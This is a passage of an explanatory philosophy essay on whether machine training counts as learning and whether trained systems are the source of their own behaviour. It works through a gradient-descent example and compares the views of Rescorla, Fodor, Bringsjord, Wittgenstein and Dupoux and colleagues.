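# Learned versus programmed behaviour: can a machine that was built, trained and powered by others learn, or move itself?

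## What is the difference between programming a machine and training it?

Many people think a computer only does what its programmers told it to do, using electricity that somebody else supplies. They usually conclude that it cannot really learn, and that whatever it seems to do is really done by the people behind it. This idea is older than electronic computers. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, could not originate anything. Larry Hauser, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, calls this arguably the first objection to artificial intelligence and certainly one of the most repeated.

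An article from Word on Fire, a Catholic media organisation, describes artificial intelligence as the work of programmers who write language into a machine for it to act on. Many users picture something similar. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey in which 45% of respondents thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and another 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. So about two thirds believed that the reply existed before anyone asked the question. Only 28% picked the correct description, that the system predicts what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Among regular users, the figure was 27%.

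The everyday claim therefore rests partly on a mistake about how current systems come to behave as they do. Correcting the mistake does not refute the claim, because people did build these systems and the electricity does come from outside. The claim also treats several largely unrelated kinds of dependence as one.

### Energy, trigger, design and aims

A system can get at least four things from outside. The first is the energy it runs on. The second is the trigger, the event that sets off a piece of behaviour now. The third is the design, the arrangement inside the system that makes this trigger lead to this behaviour rather than another. (The philosopher Fred Dretske calls the trigger the "triggering cause" and whatever produced the arrangement the "structuring cause".) The fourth is the aim, which is what the behaviour is for, or what would count as its succeeding.

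| System | Energy | Trigger | Design | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Household current or a battery | A change of temperature at the sensor | An engineer's rule for switching the furnace | The temperature the occupant chose |
| Wound watch | The hand that wound the spring | None after the winding | The watchmaker's gears | The owner's wish to know the time |
| Rat in a maze | Food | Release into the maze, then smells and turnings | Evolution, growth and the rat's own earlier runs | The rat's hunger, which the experimenter exploits |
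| Language model | Electricity for a data centre | A user's message | Engineers' code, plus the results of training | The developer's standards and the user's request |

The thermostat shows how separate the columns are. In an example that Hauser borrows from the computer scientist John McCarthy, someone holds dry ice next to the sensor in a warm room, and the furnace comes on. The occupant's aim and the thermostat's design have not changed. The design connects the furnace to the state of the sensor, so a cold sensor triggers the furnace even when the room is warm.

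A wound watch is a difficult case for anyone who puts much weight on where a machine's energy comes from. It runs for a day or so without taking in energy or being prompted, which makes it more self-contained than a rat. Yet few people would credit the watch with behaviour of its own and deny it to the rat, so the distinction they have in mind is probably not about energy alone. A difference in design looks more promising. The rat turns left at the second junction partly because it turned left there yesterday and found food, whereas nothing that happened to the watch yesterday taught it to keep time.

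People often forget to ask who set a machine's aims. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, which are language models with added tools such as memory and a web browser, as systems built to pursue goals, and notes that users often specify those goals in ordinary language. An agent may work out a long series of steps that nobody dictated and still depend on a person for its goal, which is different from depending on people for electricity.

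### Writing the rule

Calling a machine "programmed" describes its design, and for most of the history of machinery, changing the design meant rebuilding the machine. Hauser's short history of tools runs from axes, which people powered with their own muscles, through animals, water and wind to the steam engine, which carried its own fire. James Watt's governor of 1788 let the engine partly regulate itself. Around 1801, Joseph-Marie Jacquard built a loom that read its pattern from punched cards, so a weaver could make a different cloth by changing the cards, without rebuilding the loom. Babbage saw that cards could also direct operations on symbols, and could carry instructions that branch, with one step to follow if a condition holds and another if it does not.

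Programmed behaviour follows a rule that a person wrote in advance. Suppose a programmer wants a machine to output three times its input. The machine multiplies the input by a number, w, and the programmer writes w = 3. An input of 2 then gives 6, an input of 5 gives 15, and anyone who wants to know why can read the 3 in the code.

Real programs are longer, but the early successes of AI worked on the same principle. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, applied rules that its builders had gathered by interviewing expert diagnosticians. *LLMersion* (2026), a paper on AI language tutors for the home, notes in its historical sketch the drawback that specialists had to author every capability. A program can contain thousands of rules, and their combined effects may surprise its author, but its behaviour is still programmed because a person wrote each rule.

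The same sketch sums up what came next in one sentence: "Machine learning replaced authorship with training."

### Finding the rule from an example

Behaviour is trained when a procedure finds the rule behind it by adjusting a system in response to data or feedback.

Suppose a second programmer also wants a machine that triples its input, but does not write the number 3 anywhere. The machine again multiplies its input by w, but w is now adjustable and starts at 1. The programmer supplies one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output, or target, is 6.

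The machine multiplies 2 by 1 and outputs 2, which is 4 too low. Squaring this difference gives the error, 16. Squaring makes the error positive whether the output is too high or too low, and makes large misses count for much more than small ones. The procedure then computes the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as w changes. For a squared error the gradient is 2 × input × (output − target), so here it is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The gradient is negative, so the error falls as w rises, and w should increase. The procedure multiplies the gradient by a small number, the step size, and subtracts the result from w. With a step size of 0.05, the new w is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

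Then the procedure does the same thing again with the same example.

| Step | w before | Output for input 2 | Squared error | Gradient | w after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 | −9.6 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 4.56 | about 2.07 | −5.76 | 2.568 |

Each step reduces the distance between w and 3 by 40%. After ten steps w is about 2.988, and after twenty it is about 2.99993. The machine then outputs slightly less than 15 for an input of 5, although the training data contained no 5.

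This procedure is called gradient descent, and the error measure is usually called a loss function. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, calls gradient descent the standard method for problems of this kind today. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes machine learning in general as having the same parts as the toy example: situations, the correct output for each, a loss, and a rule that must assign an output to every situation, including new ones. The true relation between situation and output is unknown, and the procedure can use only examples.

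People wrote the update rule and the error measure, and they chose the data and the step size. A bad step size would have ruined the result. At 0.25, for example, w jumps between 1 and 5 forever. People also chose the form of the rule, which is the easiest choice to overlook. A single example in which 2 becomes 6 fits "add 4" exactly as well as "multiply by 3". The machine learned to triple because its builder had given it an adjustable number to multiply by. If the builder had given it an adjustable number to add, it would have learned to add 4 from the same example, and its answer for input 5 would have been 9.

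Nobody wrote the final weight, 2.99993, or any number near it into the code. A reader who has the code but not the example cannot tell what the finished machine will do. If the target changes from 6 to 8 and the code stays the same, w goes to 4.

The difference is easy to exaggerate. In the toy case, nobody wrote the trained machine's number, but anyone could have predicted it by solving 2w = 6 in their head. Someone who compared the two machines after training, with no record of how they were made, would find that one multiplies by 3 and the other by a number extremely close to 3. Programmed and trained behaviour therefore differ in their history, even when the rule itself is the same. Anyone who thinks that training gives a machine a better claim to its behaviour has to explain why the history of a rule should matter so much.

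### From one weight to billions

A neural network is this arrangement repeated on an enormous scale. It consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large language model has billions of weights. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the gradient for all of them at once, and each then moves a little in the direction that reduces the error, as w did. In a language model's training examples, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the word that came next (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word), so nobody has to label anything by hand. According to Bengio and colleagues, this first stage of training exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

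At this scale, nobody writes the final weights or foresees what they will be. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states in its summary, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." The result is a web of connections that no human can easily decipher. The researchers tried to make the web more readable by training small language models with most of the weights forced to be zero. One task was to finish a piece of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In their most readable models, they found a small group of connections that detects which mark opened the text, ignores everything in between, and copies the mark at the end. This group still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed at the task when they deleted those few connections.

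A competent programmer could write that rule in a line or two. Here a training procedure produced it, and people discovered afterwards what it was. This is a clear example of trained behaviour, although it comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could only partly explain more complicated behaviours.

*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), a study of how defence ministries buy AI, points out that humans play a greater role over the life of a machine-learning system than they do in traditional programming. They collect and clean the data, filter out what they do not want the model to learn, run tests, watch how the system performs in use and train it again. They influence its behaviour greatly, but mostly through data and feedback, and they often learn what they have produced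 only by testing it. It can therefore be true that nobody programmed a system to do something, even if hundreds of people worked on it for a year.

### Answers, rewards and use

The one-weight machine is trained by supervised learning, which compares each output with a given correct answer. Training a model to predict the next word is also supervised learning, as Rothschild argues, even though the answers come from the text itself and not from a human teacher.

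In reinforcement learning, the system receives numerical rewards for its actions instead of correct answers, and it comes to choose actions that earn more. If the tripling machine had been trained this way, it would have output 2 and received a low score, without being told that the answer was 6. It would have had to try other values of w and keep those that scored better. Board games are harder, because the only raw signal is a win or a loss after a long series of moves, any of which might have been responsible. Rothschild describes the standard solution, in which the system trains itself to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets for its earlier ones. These later estimates stand in for the correct answers that the game does not supply. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, an early example of learning from play, eventually outplayed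 Samuel.

Developers of language models use both methods. After the first stage of training, they train the model further on chosen examples, or they score its outputs and adjust the weights so that higher-scoring outputs become "more likely" (*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, 2026). The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right.

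Deployment is the use of a system after training, usually with its weights fixed. The maker of the tripling machine could copy 2.99993 into a pocket device and leave out the example, the error measure and the update rule. The device would triple numbers for years without changing. Most language models are deployed in roughly this way, although developers may train them further and release new versions.

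As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a deployed model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation. The model can still seem to be changing, because it replies differently to different instructions and may improve at a task when a user includes a few examples in the message (in-context learning). Sienicki and Sienicki compare it to a thermostat, which responds to every change in temperature by a rule that may never change. Responding to the world is therefore not sufficient evidence of learning. Whether improvement within a single conversation counts as learning is harder to settle, because it depends on what learning is.

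### Two questions

Whether a trained system has learned is a separate question from whether it is the source of what it does. People commonly answer no to both, usually in the same statement.

Whether something has learned depends on whether past events changed it in the right sort of way. This is easy to decide if the definition of learning is broad enough. The broadest definition Rothschild considers counts any computational process that uses input data to improve performance as learning. It includes the one-weight machine, but also a word processor that changes the font when somebody selects a new one. If that is too broad, the hard part is saying what a stricter definition should require.

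The question of whether something is the source of its own behaviour is much older than computers. Daniel Coren begins his dissertation, *Aristotle on Animal Self-Motion*, with a pen on a desk. If you slide the pen across the desk, it moves because you moved it, but when you cross the room, you appear to move yourself. A thing that is the source of its own motion is traditionally called a self-mover, and George (2025) reports that Aristotle defined life by this capacity.

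Whether a machine can learn and whether it can move itself are separate questions. Even if the tripling machine learned to triple, it still sits inert until somebody enters a number, and it then serves that person's purpose, so learning has not obviously made it the source of anything it does. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a language model can adapt its responses without having any means of acting on the world. A newborn foal is the opposite case. It gets to its feet within hours of birth, with almost no time to learn how, yet if any animal moves itself, the foal does.

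The reasons for denying that a machine moves itself also don't carry over to whether it learns, or vice versa. A computer's reliance on outside electricity may be relevant to whether it moves itself, but it is hard to see how it could matter to whether an example caused w to go from 1 to nearly 3. Fixed weights suggest that a deployed model has stopped learning, at least in the sense of changing its weights, but they don't settle whether a plan it produces is its own.

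The two questions may still be connected. The table lists the rat's earlier runs through the maze under design, and one could argue that a system that partly shaped its own design through experience has a claim to its behaviour that a watch can never have. But that would be a substantial argument about why learning matters to ownership, and someone could reject it while accepting that machines learn.

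## Does training count as learning?

A definition of learning that covers both the tripling machine and a word processor changing its font is too broad to be much use. Rothschild notes that, by the same definition, an old-fashioned chess program learns whenever it registers its opponent's move and picks a reply. To separate machine learning from these cases, he also requires the system to draw inferences from a substantial pool of data and to have a large, usually continuous range of possible responses.

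The training of a language model easily meets both conditions. The tripling machine has the continuous range, but its one example is hardly a pool of data. However, these conditions describe a style of engineering and don't explain why people also use the word "learning" for what rats and schoolchildren do.

### Change, improvement and experience

Psychologists usually define learning by its effect on behaviour. Michael Domjan's textbook, quoted in *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2018), defines it as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour that results from earlier experience with the same or similar stimuli or responses. The word "mechanisms" separates learning from performance, since a tired rat may run a maze slowly without having forgotten the way. The clause about similar stimuli seems to exclude the word processor, because the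 user clicks on a menu and the change appears in the response to the letter keys.

Training fits this definition well. The weight is the mechanism, the change outlasts the example, and it came from an earlier encounter with a number and its correct output. But the definition may be too broad. A leather shoe that moulds to a foot also undergoes a lasting change in how it responds to pressure, because of earlier pressure. This isn't a problem for psychologists, because they apply the definition to animals. People mostly agree on what counts as behaviour and experience in animals, but they dispute what counts as either in machines.

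The computer scientist Tom Mitchell wrote in 1997 that a program learns from experience if its performance at a class of tasks, as measured by some performance measure, improves with that experience (quoted in Kodelja, 2019, *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*). For a checkers program, the task is playing checkers, the measure is its ability to win, and the experience is games against itself. For the tripling machine, the task is tripling numbers, the measure is squared error, and the experience is the repeated example. The machine learned by Mitchell's definition, because its squared error on an input of 5 fell from 100 before training to about one ten-millionth after twenty steps.

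Mitchell's definition usefully requires people to state what a system has learned and by what measure, since a system can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. However, it still counts a word processor as learning. If the task is printing letters in the font the user wants, the measure is the share of letters in that font, and the experience is the user's selection, then performance improves with experience, unless "experience" means something more than input.

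In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls learning "tuning parameters to data", which is what gradient descent does. He was not arguing for machine learning but defending the claim that Noam Chomsky's theory of how children acquire grammar, in which experience sets a few parameters of an innate system, is still a theory of learning.

Arthur Samuel, by contrast, used the ordinary word "learning" in his 1959 paper on checkers. He wrote of programming a computer to behave in a way that people would describe as learning if a human or an animal did it. His program used rote learning, which stored board positions with their scores, and a method of generalising from play. The rote version soon imitated master play in the opening but was always poor in the middle game, while the generalising version opened weakly but played a good middle game. Kodelja argues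 that if the rote version learned, in the way that a person learns by rote, then more sophisticated programs must have learned too. But some philosophers deny that a person can learn even by rote without understanding something.

### Does learning require knowledge?

D. W. Hamlyn, a philosopher of education, held that learning must at least involve acquiring knowledge through experience, and that any resulting change in behaviour must come from that knowledge. He concluded that conditioning is not learning, so Pavlov's dog does not learn merely by coming to salivate at a bell that food has regularly followed. Kodelja, who reports these claims, also quotes Hamlyn as saying that a person learning by rote has to understand what is going on. Storing checkers positions in a table would not count as learning by that standard.

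Whether training counts as learning on this account depends on what kind of knowledge it has to produce. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and they have usually held that the first requires a true belief with a good justification. Even if we grant that the tripling machine has something like a belief, its justification is bad, because its only example fits "add 4" equally well. A second example, in which 5 becomes 15, would help, because adding the same number each time could not produce both results. More data can therefore provide something like justification.

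It is easier to grant that a machine knows how to do something than that it knows something to be true. A pianist's skill is not obviously a stock of justified beliefs, and philosophers disagree over whether it is an ability or a disposition. A trained checkers program seems capable of having either. Hamlyn could still insist on understanding, but his definition would then depend on it, and he would need to say how much understanding a skill like playing the piano requires.

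Hamlyn's verdict on conditioning is also outdated. It fits an older view in which a new stimulus merely comes to trigger an old response. Robert Rescorla, one of the main theorists of conditioning, rejected that view in 1988 and concluded, in a passage Rothschild quotes, that conditioning involves "the learning of relations among events". If the dog has learned that the bell predicts food, it has learned something about its world, and anyone who grants that dogs know things could call this knowledge. Kodelja takes Hamlyn to be talking only about human learning, and points out that almost nobody denies that animals learn.

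### The pill and the lesson

The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that a person could acquire a concept without learning it. His examples, quoted in *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011), are surgical implantation, a blow to the head and swallowing a pill. Suppose a woman swallows a pill that gives her Latin, and a few hours later she is reading Virgil. The pill has changed her lastingly, and she would now do far better on any Latin test. Yet most people would say that she got her Latin without learning it, unlike a friend who spent four years studying grammar and vocabulary.

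Fodor thought the difference was evidence. The friend's textbooks and her teacher's corrections gave her evidence about Latin, whereas the pill had the right effect without being evidence of anything. He therefore held that learning is a rational process, and the only process he could see that would qualify was forming and testing hypotheses.

This led him to conclude that if hypothesis testing is the only possible way to learn a concept, nobody has ever learned one. To learn the concept "green or triangular" this way, you would have to test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. But you can't consider that hypothesis unless you can already think of things as green or triangular, which means you already have the concept. Hypothesis testing therefore cannot give anyone a new concept.

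Margolis and Laurence reject both halves of the argument. They answer the charge of circularity with the example of a dancer who misses a class on a complicated Scottish country dance and later watches her classmates perform it. Her first idea of the sequence is wrong, so she watches again, corrects it and fills in gaps. She forms the concept of the whole dance only after she notices the one move she had been leaving out, so she had all her evidence before she had the concept. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (2025) draws on computer science and information theory to reach the same general conclusion, that people do learn new concepts in an important sense.

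Their other reply, which matters more for machines, is that much ordinary learning involves no testing of hypotheses. Nobody memorises a phone number by guessing what it might be and looking for confirmation. A person who sees a black swan for the first time can form the concept on the spot, and a student can learn the concept of a valid argument from the teacher's definition. Margolis and Laurence think that these cases differ from the pill because they involve a mechanism whose function is to extract information from the environment, and which does so reliably, so the result reflects what was there. A child who gets the concept of a zebra from meeting zebras would have got the concept of a lion, through the same mechanism, if she had met lions. If a blow to the head gave her the concept of a zebra, its match with any real zebras would be a remarkable coincidence.

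Weiskopf similarly argues in *The Origins of Concepts* (2008) that learning a concept means coming to use a new representation through psychological processes that are sensitive to epistemic factors, roughly the things that bear on whether a thought is correct. Neither account is a full definition. Margolis and Laurence admit that they don't have one, and note that Fodor couldn't fairly object, since he spent much of his career arguing that hardly any ordinary concept can be defined.

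By this standard, gradient descent looks much more like the lesson than the pill. With a different target, the same procedure would have produced a different weight. The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the last output was, and a correct output produces no adjustment. The pill would put the same Latin into the woman's head even if the Romans had spoken another language.

Writing w = 3 into the code is closer to the pill. The number is right because the programmer already knew the answer, and the machine received no evidence about it. The same is true of the pocket device that receives a copy of the finished weight, so of the three machines, only the trained one learned to triple numbers.

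A defender of Fodor could object that "multiply by 3" was available to the trained machine from the beginning, because its builder let w take any value. Margolis and Laurence answer by distinguishing a concept that is fully prepared in advance from one that is merely a possible arrangement of parts the mind already has. Every English novel is a possible arrangement of the alphabet, but somebody still has to write it. Similarly, 3 was only a possible value of w until training set it.

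A more serious worry is that gradient descent is like surgery, because a separate program computes and makes the changes, and the network doesn't judge whether the example was good evidence. But people don't direct the changes in their synapses when they memorise a phone number either. Margolis and Laurence argue that a learner need not recognise evidence as evidence, provided that the learner's cognitive mechanisms reliably track the environment. Anyone who requires such recognition must follow Hamlyn in denying that much of what animals and small children do is learning. The update program may still not be part of the network, but this bears more on who or what did the learning than on whether any took place.

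### Is it the kind of learning that animals do?

Gradient descent could satisfy all these definitions and still be nothing like learning in nature. Rothschild thinks the two do resemble each other. He uses the success of AI to defend a modest version of associationism, the old theory that minds learn by forming and adjusting associations in response to experience.

The closest match is with a theory of conditioning that Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Let V be how strongly the signals in front of an animal lead it to expect food, and let λ be the strength of expectation that the food warrants. In a simplified form, their rule for each trial is:

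change in V = rate × (λ − V)

The animal learns in proportion to its error, and when it fully expects the food it stops learning. The tripling machine's update has exactly the same form. For its one example the gradient is 4 × (2w − 6), and subtracting 0.05 times this from w gives:

change in w = 0.4 × (3 − w)

With a rate of 0.4, a dog that starts with no expectation of food would follow the same curve as the machine.

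| Trials completed | Distance of w from 3 | Gap between V and λ (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.216 |

Rescorla himself called the simple error-correcting rule used in neural networks "virtually identical" to the theory. The rule predicts that if a rat already expects food when it sees a light, and an experimenter then sounds a bell together with the light, the rat will learn little about the bell. Food follows the bell every time, but the rat already expects it, so there is no error to learn from. Experimenters have observed this effect, called blocking, which is hard to explain if animals simply associate whatever occurs together.

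Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is unconvinced that supervised learning has a counterpart in nature, and points out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild concedes that nature doesn't provide labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. The actual input serves as the right answer, as the next word does for a language model. Dopamine signals in mammals also track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got, which closely parallels the way game-playing systems learn to judge positions. Predictive processing is a contested theory of the whole brain, so the dopamine evidence seems to be the stronger support.

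Rothschild's other main argument is that the old objection that association is too weak to account for human thought is no longer plausible, now that networks trained by gradual error correction write, reason and beat people at Go. As late as 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why neural networks could not explain structured thinking, or learning from a single instance. Rothschild also thinks it matters that much the same procedure works for language, images and games, because associationists had always claimed that one or two basic mechanisms lay behind very different skills. The networks' success removes an objection to associationism, but it can't show that brains work this way.

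Rothschild asks what would follow *if* today's AI systems were useful models of human learning, and leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to find out whether they are. The systems train on far more data than any person encounters, use algorithms that the brain is not known to implement, and fail in ways that people don't. He notes that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of physical systems that obey them, even with extensive data.

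His associationism also covers only the slow process of training. When a trained model works through a problem step by step, the process looks more like reasoning than conditioning. Much of the success of deep learning also comes from structure that the associationists never imagined. Vision networks, for instance, are built to process every small patch of an image in the same way. Children may likewise start with built-in expectations about number, space or other agents, and the success of AI doesn't rule this out.

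Still, the update rules for Pavlov's dog and the machine are nearly the same. Anyone who accepts that the dog learned but denies that the machine did therefore has to point to some other difference, perhaps in what the dog understands or feels.

### The case that machines don't really learn

Bringsjord and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their title asks whether machine-learning machines learn, and their answer is no. They start from mathematics, where they think people have known since Euclid what learning is. On their account, an agent has really learned a function on the natural numbers only if:

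1. the agent understands the formal definition of the function;
2. the agent can produce the correct output for every natural number, given unlimited time, space and energy;
3. the agent can prove that those outputs are correct.

These conditions are necessary, and there may be others. Because "understands" is a notoriously unclear word, a test replaces the first condition. The agent must correctly answer questions about the definition and support each answer with a correct proof that the agent itself discovered and expressed.

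Their example is a student who comes home from school and says she has learned the factorial function, which multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to n. A parent asks whether n! is always greater than n + (n + 1). It isn't, since 3! is 6 and 3 + 4 is 7, but it is greater from n = 4 onwards, and she can prove this by induction. The parent asks whether the factorial of every number above 1 is even. It is, because 2 is one of the factors. A student who can do all this has really learned the function.

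The machine in this argument is a neural network. It receives pairs of numbers, each labelled according to whether the pair belongs to a function, and in the long run it gives the right outputs with at most a finite number of mistakes. The argument divides into two cases, depending on whether an ordinary computer could in principle compute the function.

In the first case, the function is uncomputable. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that human beings can do more than any ordinary computer, and so can learn some uncomputable functions. One candidate is the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest row of 1s that a simple computing machine of a given size can print before it halts. A neural network cannot learn such a function because it is an ordinary computation. In the second case, the function is computable, like the factorial. The network might output the right numbers, but it can't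 state the definition or prove anything, so it fails the first and third conditions. Since every function falls under one case or the other, Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the machine has really learned nothing.

Few people would accept the assumption about human powers, but the argument hardly needs it, because it depends mainly on the second case. If humans can't compute the Busy Beaver function either, they haven't learned it, and machines are no worse off.

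The verdict is fair for simple networks. The tripling machine can't prove anything, and it even fails the second condition, because with a weight of 2.99993 it turns 10,000 into 29,999.3. But the formal version of the argument, in an appendix, supports less than the title suggests. It starts from the assumption that a machine has really learned a function and that meeting the conditions for machine learning guaranteed this. The guarantee would have to include proofs, but the conditions don't mention them, so there is a contradiction. This shows that machine learning does not *guarantee* real learning. A machine that meets the conditions could still really learn, just as some pupils learn at school even though going to school doesn't guarantee it.

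Bringsjord and colleagues' argument that no trained machine really learns also depends on a claim about what such machines can do. They wrote in 2018 that the available models could not even reproduce a function's definition along with some easy proofs. That is no longer true. The AI systems of 2026 prove new theorems in a form that a computer can check line by line, and they could easily answer the questions about factorials. They acquired this ability through training on text that includes definitions and proofs, and on their own scored attempts.

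By the tests Bringsjord and his colleagues set, some trained machines now seem to have really learned the factorial function. A natural objection is that these machines produce proofs without understanding them. Bringsjord has elsewhere defended John Searle's Chinese room argument, which is meant to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. But he and his colleagues deliberately did not rely on that argument here, and used tests to stand in for understanding.

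The standard is also too demanding for most of what people call learning. Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that a toad can learn, although it obviously can't learn a mathematical function in their sense. They agree that it can't learn the function, but reply that by the mathematics of machine learning a toad-level AI *could*, which they find absurd. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because a toad that stops snapping at bees after being stung has learned something, even if it can't learn the factorial function.

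They also consider six kinds of learning that psychologists study, including conditioning, imitation and the detection of statistical patterns, and find real learning in none of them, except possibly in some classroom instruction. Kodelja concludes that they have defined the highest form of human learning, and that machine learning can fall short of it and still be learning. This seems right, because most adults would fail the test, as would a child who knows her times tables but can't prove any of them.

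Bringsjord and colleagues appeal to ordinary language, and argue that a young field shouldn't be allowed to overturn what people have meant for millennia by learning mathematics. But people have also long said that dogs learn to sit and babies learn to walk. Bringsjord and colleagues think their case would be even stronger outside mathematics. They say an aspiring writer must write stories, learn from readers' reactions and try again, and they found it hard to imagine machines doing this. Developers now train language models in a loop that is at least similar, in which the model produces text, receives a score and changes accordingly, though a score contains much less information than a good reader's criticism.

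They still give one good reason to be cautious about what a machine has learned. They mention vision systems that have labelled a turtle a gun with 99% confidence. A pupil who has learned about factorials will not answer "24" when a teacher asks for the factorial of a turtle. A system can do well on the inputs its makers thought to test and yet have learned something quite different from what they suppose.

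### Following a rule

The philosopher Stuart Shanker, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a different objection to saying that machines learn. On his view, learning a rule means becoming answerable to it, not just coming to behave in line with it. A child who has learned to count in twos treats "2, 4, 6, 9" as a mistake. She can correct herself and other people, and can give the rule as her reason. When the tripling machine outputs 14.99965 for an input of 5, the output is wrong by our standard, but the machine only has a disposition to produce certain numbers, and nothing in it treats any of them as wrong.

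Training compares each output with a target and makes a correction when the output misses. One reply to the objection is that training therefore contains a standard. This does not settle the matter, because a thermostat also corrects deviations, and being pushed towards a target is different from recognising an error. The objection is convincing for the tripling machine.

The argument is less convincing for a system that can state a rule, apply it to new cases, find the faulty line in somebody else's proof and withdraw its own proof when a user points out a gap. Teachers rely on much the same behaviour to decide whether a pupil has grasped a rule. Followers of Wittgenstein can't easily dismiss this as mere behaviour, because he looked to public practices of teaching and correction for the difference between following a rule and merely matching it, and he was suspicious of appeals to a hidden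 inner process. They could answer that a language model doesn't really take part in those practices because it has nothing at stake in getting things right, but many pupils have very little at stake in getting long division right.

A more radical version appeals to how people use words. Danziger (2018), in *Where Intelligence Lies*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. If "learn" works in the same way, machines cannot learn because of what the word means, however well they perform. Danziger attributes a similar view to Alan Turing, who nevertheless expected usage to change once machines behaved intelligently enough. The usage of "learn" has largely changed, and in any case how people use the word reveals little about the machines.

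Even if Shanker is right that machines don't learn rules, they might still learn in the way that toads and babies do. The toad that avoids bees isn't following a rule that it could cite or violate, and neither is a baby who learns to recognise her mother's voice.

### Lived experience

A simpler reason many people doubt that machines learn is that nothing ever happens to a machine. A child learns about heat by touching a hot stove and getting burned, while a language model has processed a great many sentences about burns. On this view, learning requires lived experience, and the "experience" in Mitchell's definition is just a technical name for data. People who raise this objection are often also concerned about what is distinctive about human beings, which is the subject of the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in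 the time of artificial intelligence.

The objection is right that "experience" can mean either an encounter that leaves a trace or something felt. Domjan's definition needs only the first meaning, which scientists who study learning generally use. They have studied in detail how the sea slug *Aplysia* comes to withdraw its gill less strongly after repeated harmless touches, and they call this learning without first settling whether the slug feels anything. If the definition required feeling, they would have to solve the problem of animal consciousness before they could say whether the slug had learned.

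People also learn about many things they never live through. Anyone who knows that Caesar crossed the Rubicon learned it from words. A schoolgirl reading about Caesar is conscious while she reads, and a defender of the objection could say that this makes the difference. But the objection would then depend on whether learning requires a conscious subject, rather than on burns and stoves. The fact that human learners are conscious doesn't show that their consciousness enables them to learn.

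Lived experience seems necessary for learning some things. If a machine feels nothing, it can't learn what a burn feels like, however many descriptions it processes, just as a person who has never tasted pineapple can't learn the taste from a book. This limits what such a machine could learn, but it is no reason to deny that the machine has learned to play checkers.

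## Who does the learning, the system or the people who train it?

Arthur Samuel wrote the procedure his checkers program used to improve, and the program went on to beat him. Most people would say that the program learned to play. But someone could also say that Samuel used a machine to discover a good way of playing, as an astronomer uses a telescope to discover a moon, and nobody thinks the telescope learns. The comparison can seem even more apt for a language model, because hundreds of people have chosen and adjusted its data and training.

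Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), a cognitive scientist and two AI researchers, make the best-developed recent case for crediting the learning to the people who train the system. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, they write that AI models learn "essentially *nothing*" once deployed, and that the learning before deployment is outsourced to human experts.

The title of Dupoux and colleagues' paper could mean three things: that a model never learned, that it learned but not by itself, or that it learned once and has now stopped. Suppose a girl studied Latin only because her parents made her, and gave it up at eighteen. She did learn Latin, though not by herself, and she is no longer learning it. Dupoux and colleagues mostly argue that models don't learn by themselves and don't go on learning. They don't really argue that models never learned, and in their conclusion they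 describe the learning of AI systems as restricted to the period before deployment, which implies that some took place.

### The child and the assembly line

Dupoux and colleagues compare training a model to an assembly line. Engineers collect and filter the data, choose a loss function or reward for each stage, and fix the order of the stages. A language model can't decide when to stop reading and start learning by trying things. If the world changes after deployment, the engineers have to build a new model or retrain the old one.

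By contrast, a toddler with a new toy may bang it at random, watch another child use it, follow her father's instructions, or stop and daydream about what it could do. She moves between these ways of learning without anyone planning the sequence.

To give machines something similar, Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. System A learns from observation, as babies do when they get used to the faces around them. At six months babies can tell individual monkeys apart as well as individual people, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces. This kind of learning handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose which data to get next and has trouble telling causes from correlations.

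System B learns from action. Babies learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling and keeping what works, rather than by copying adults. Learning from action can reveal causes and produce new solutions, but it usually takes many attempts. The two systems can help each other, since a model of the world lets an agent plan before it acts, and acting gives it more useful things to observe.

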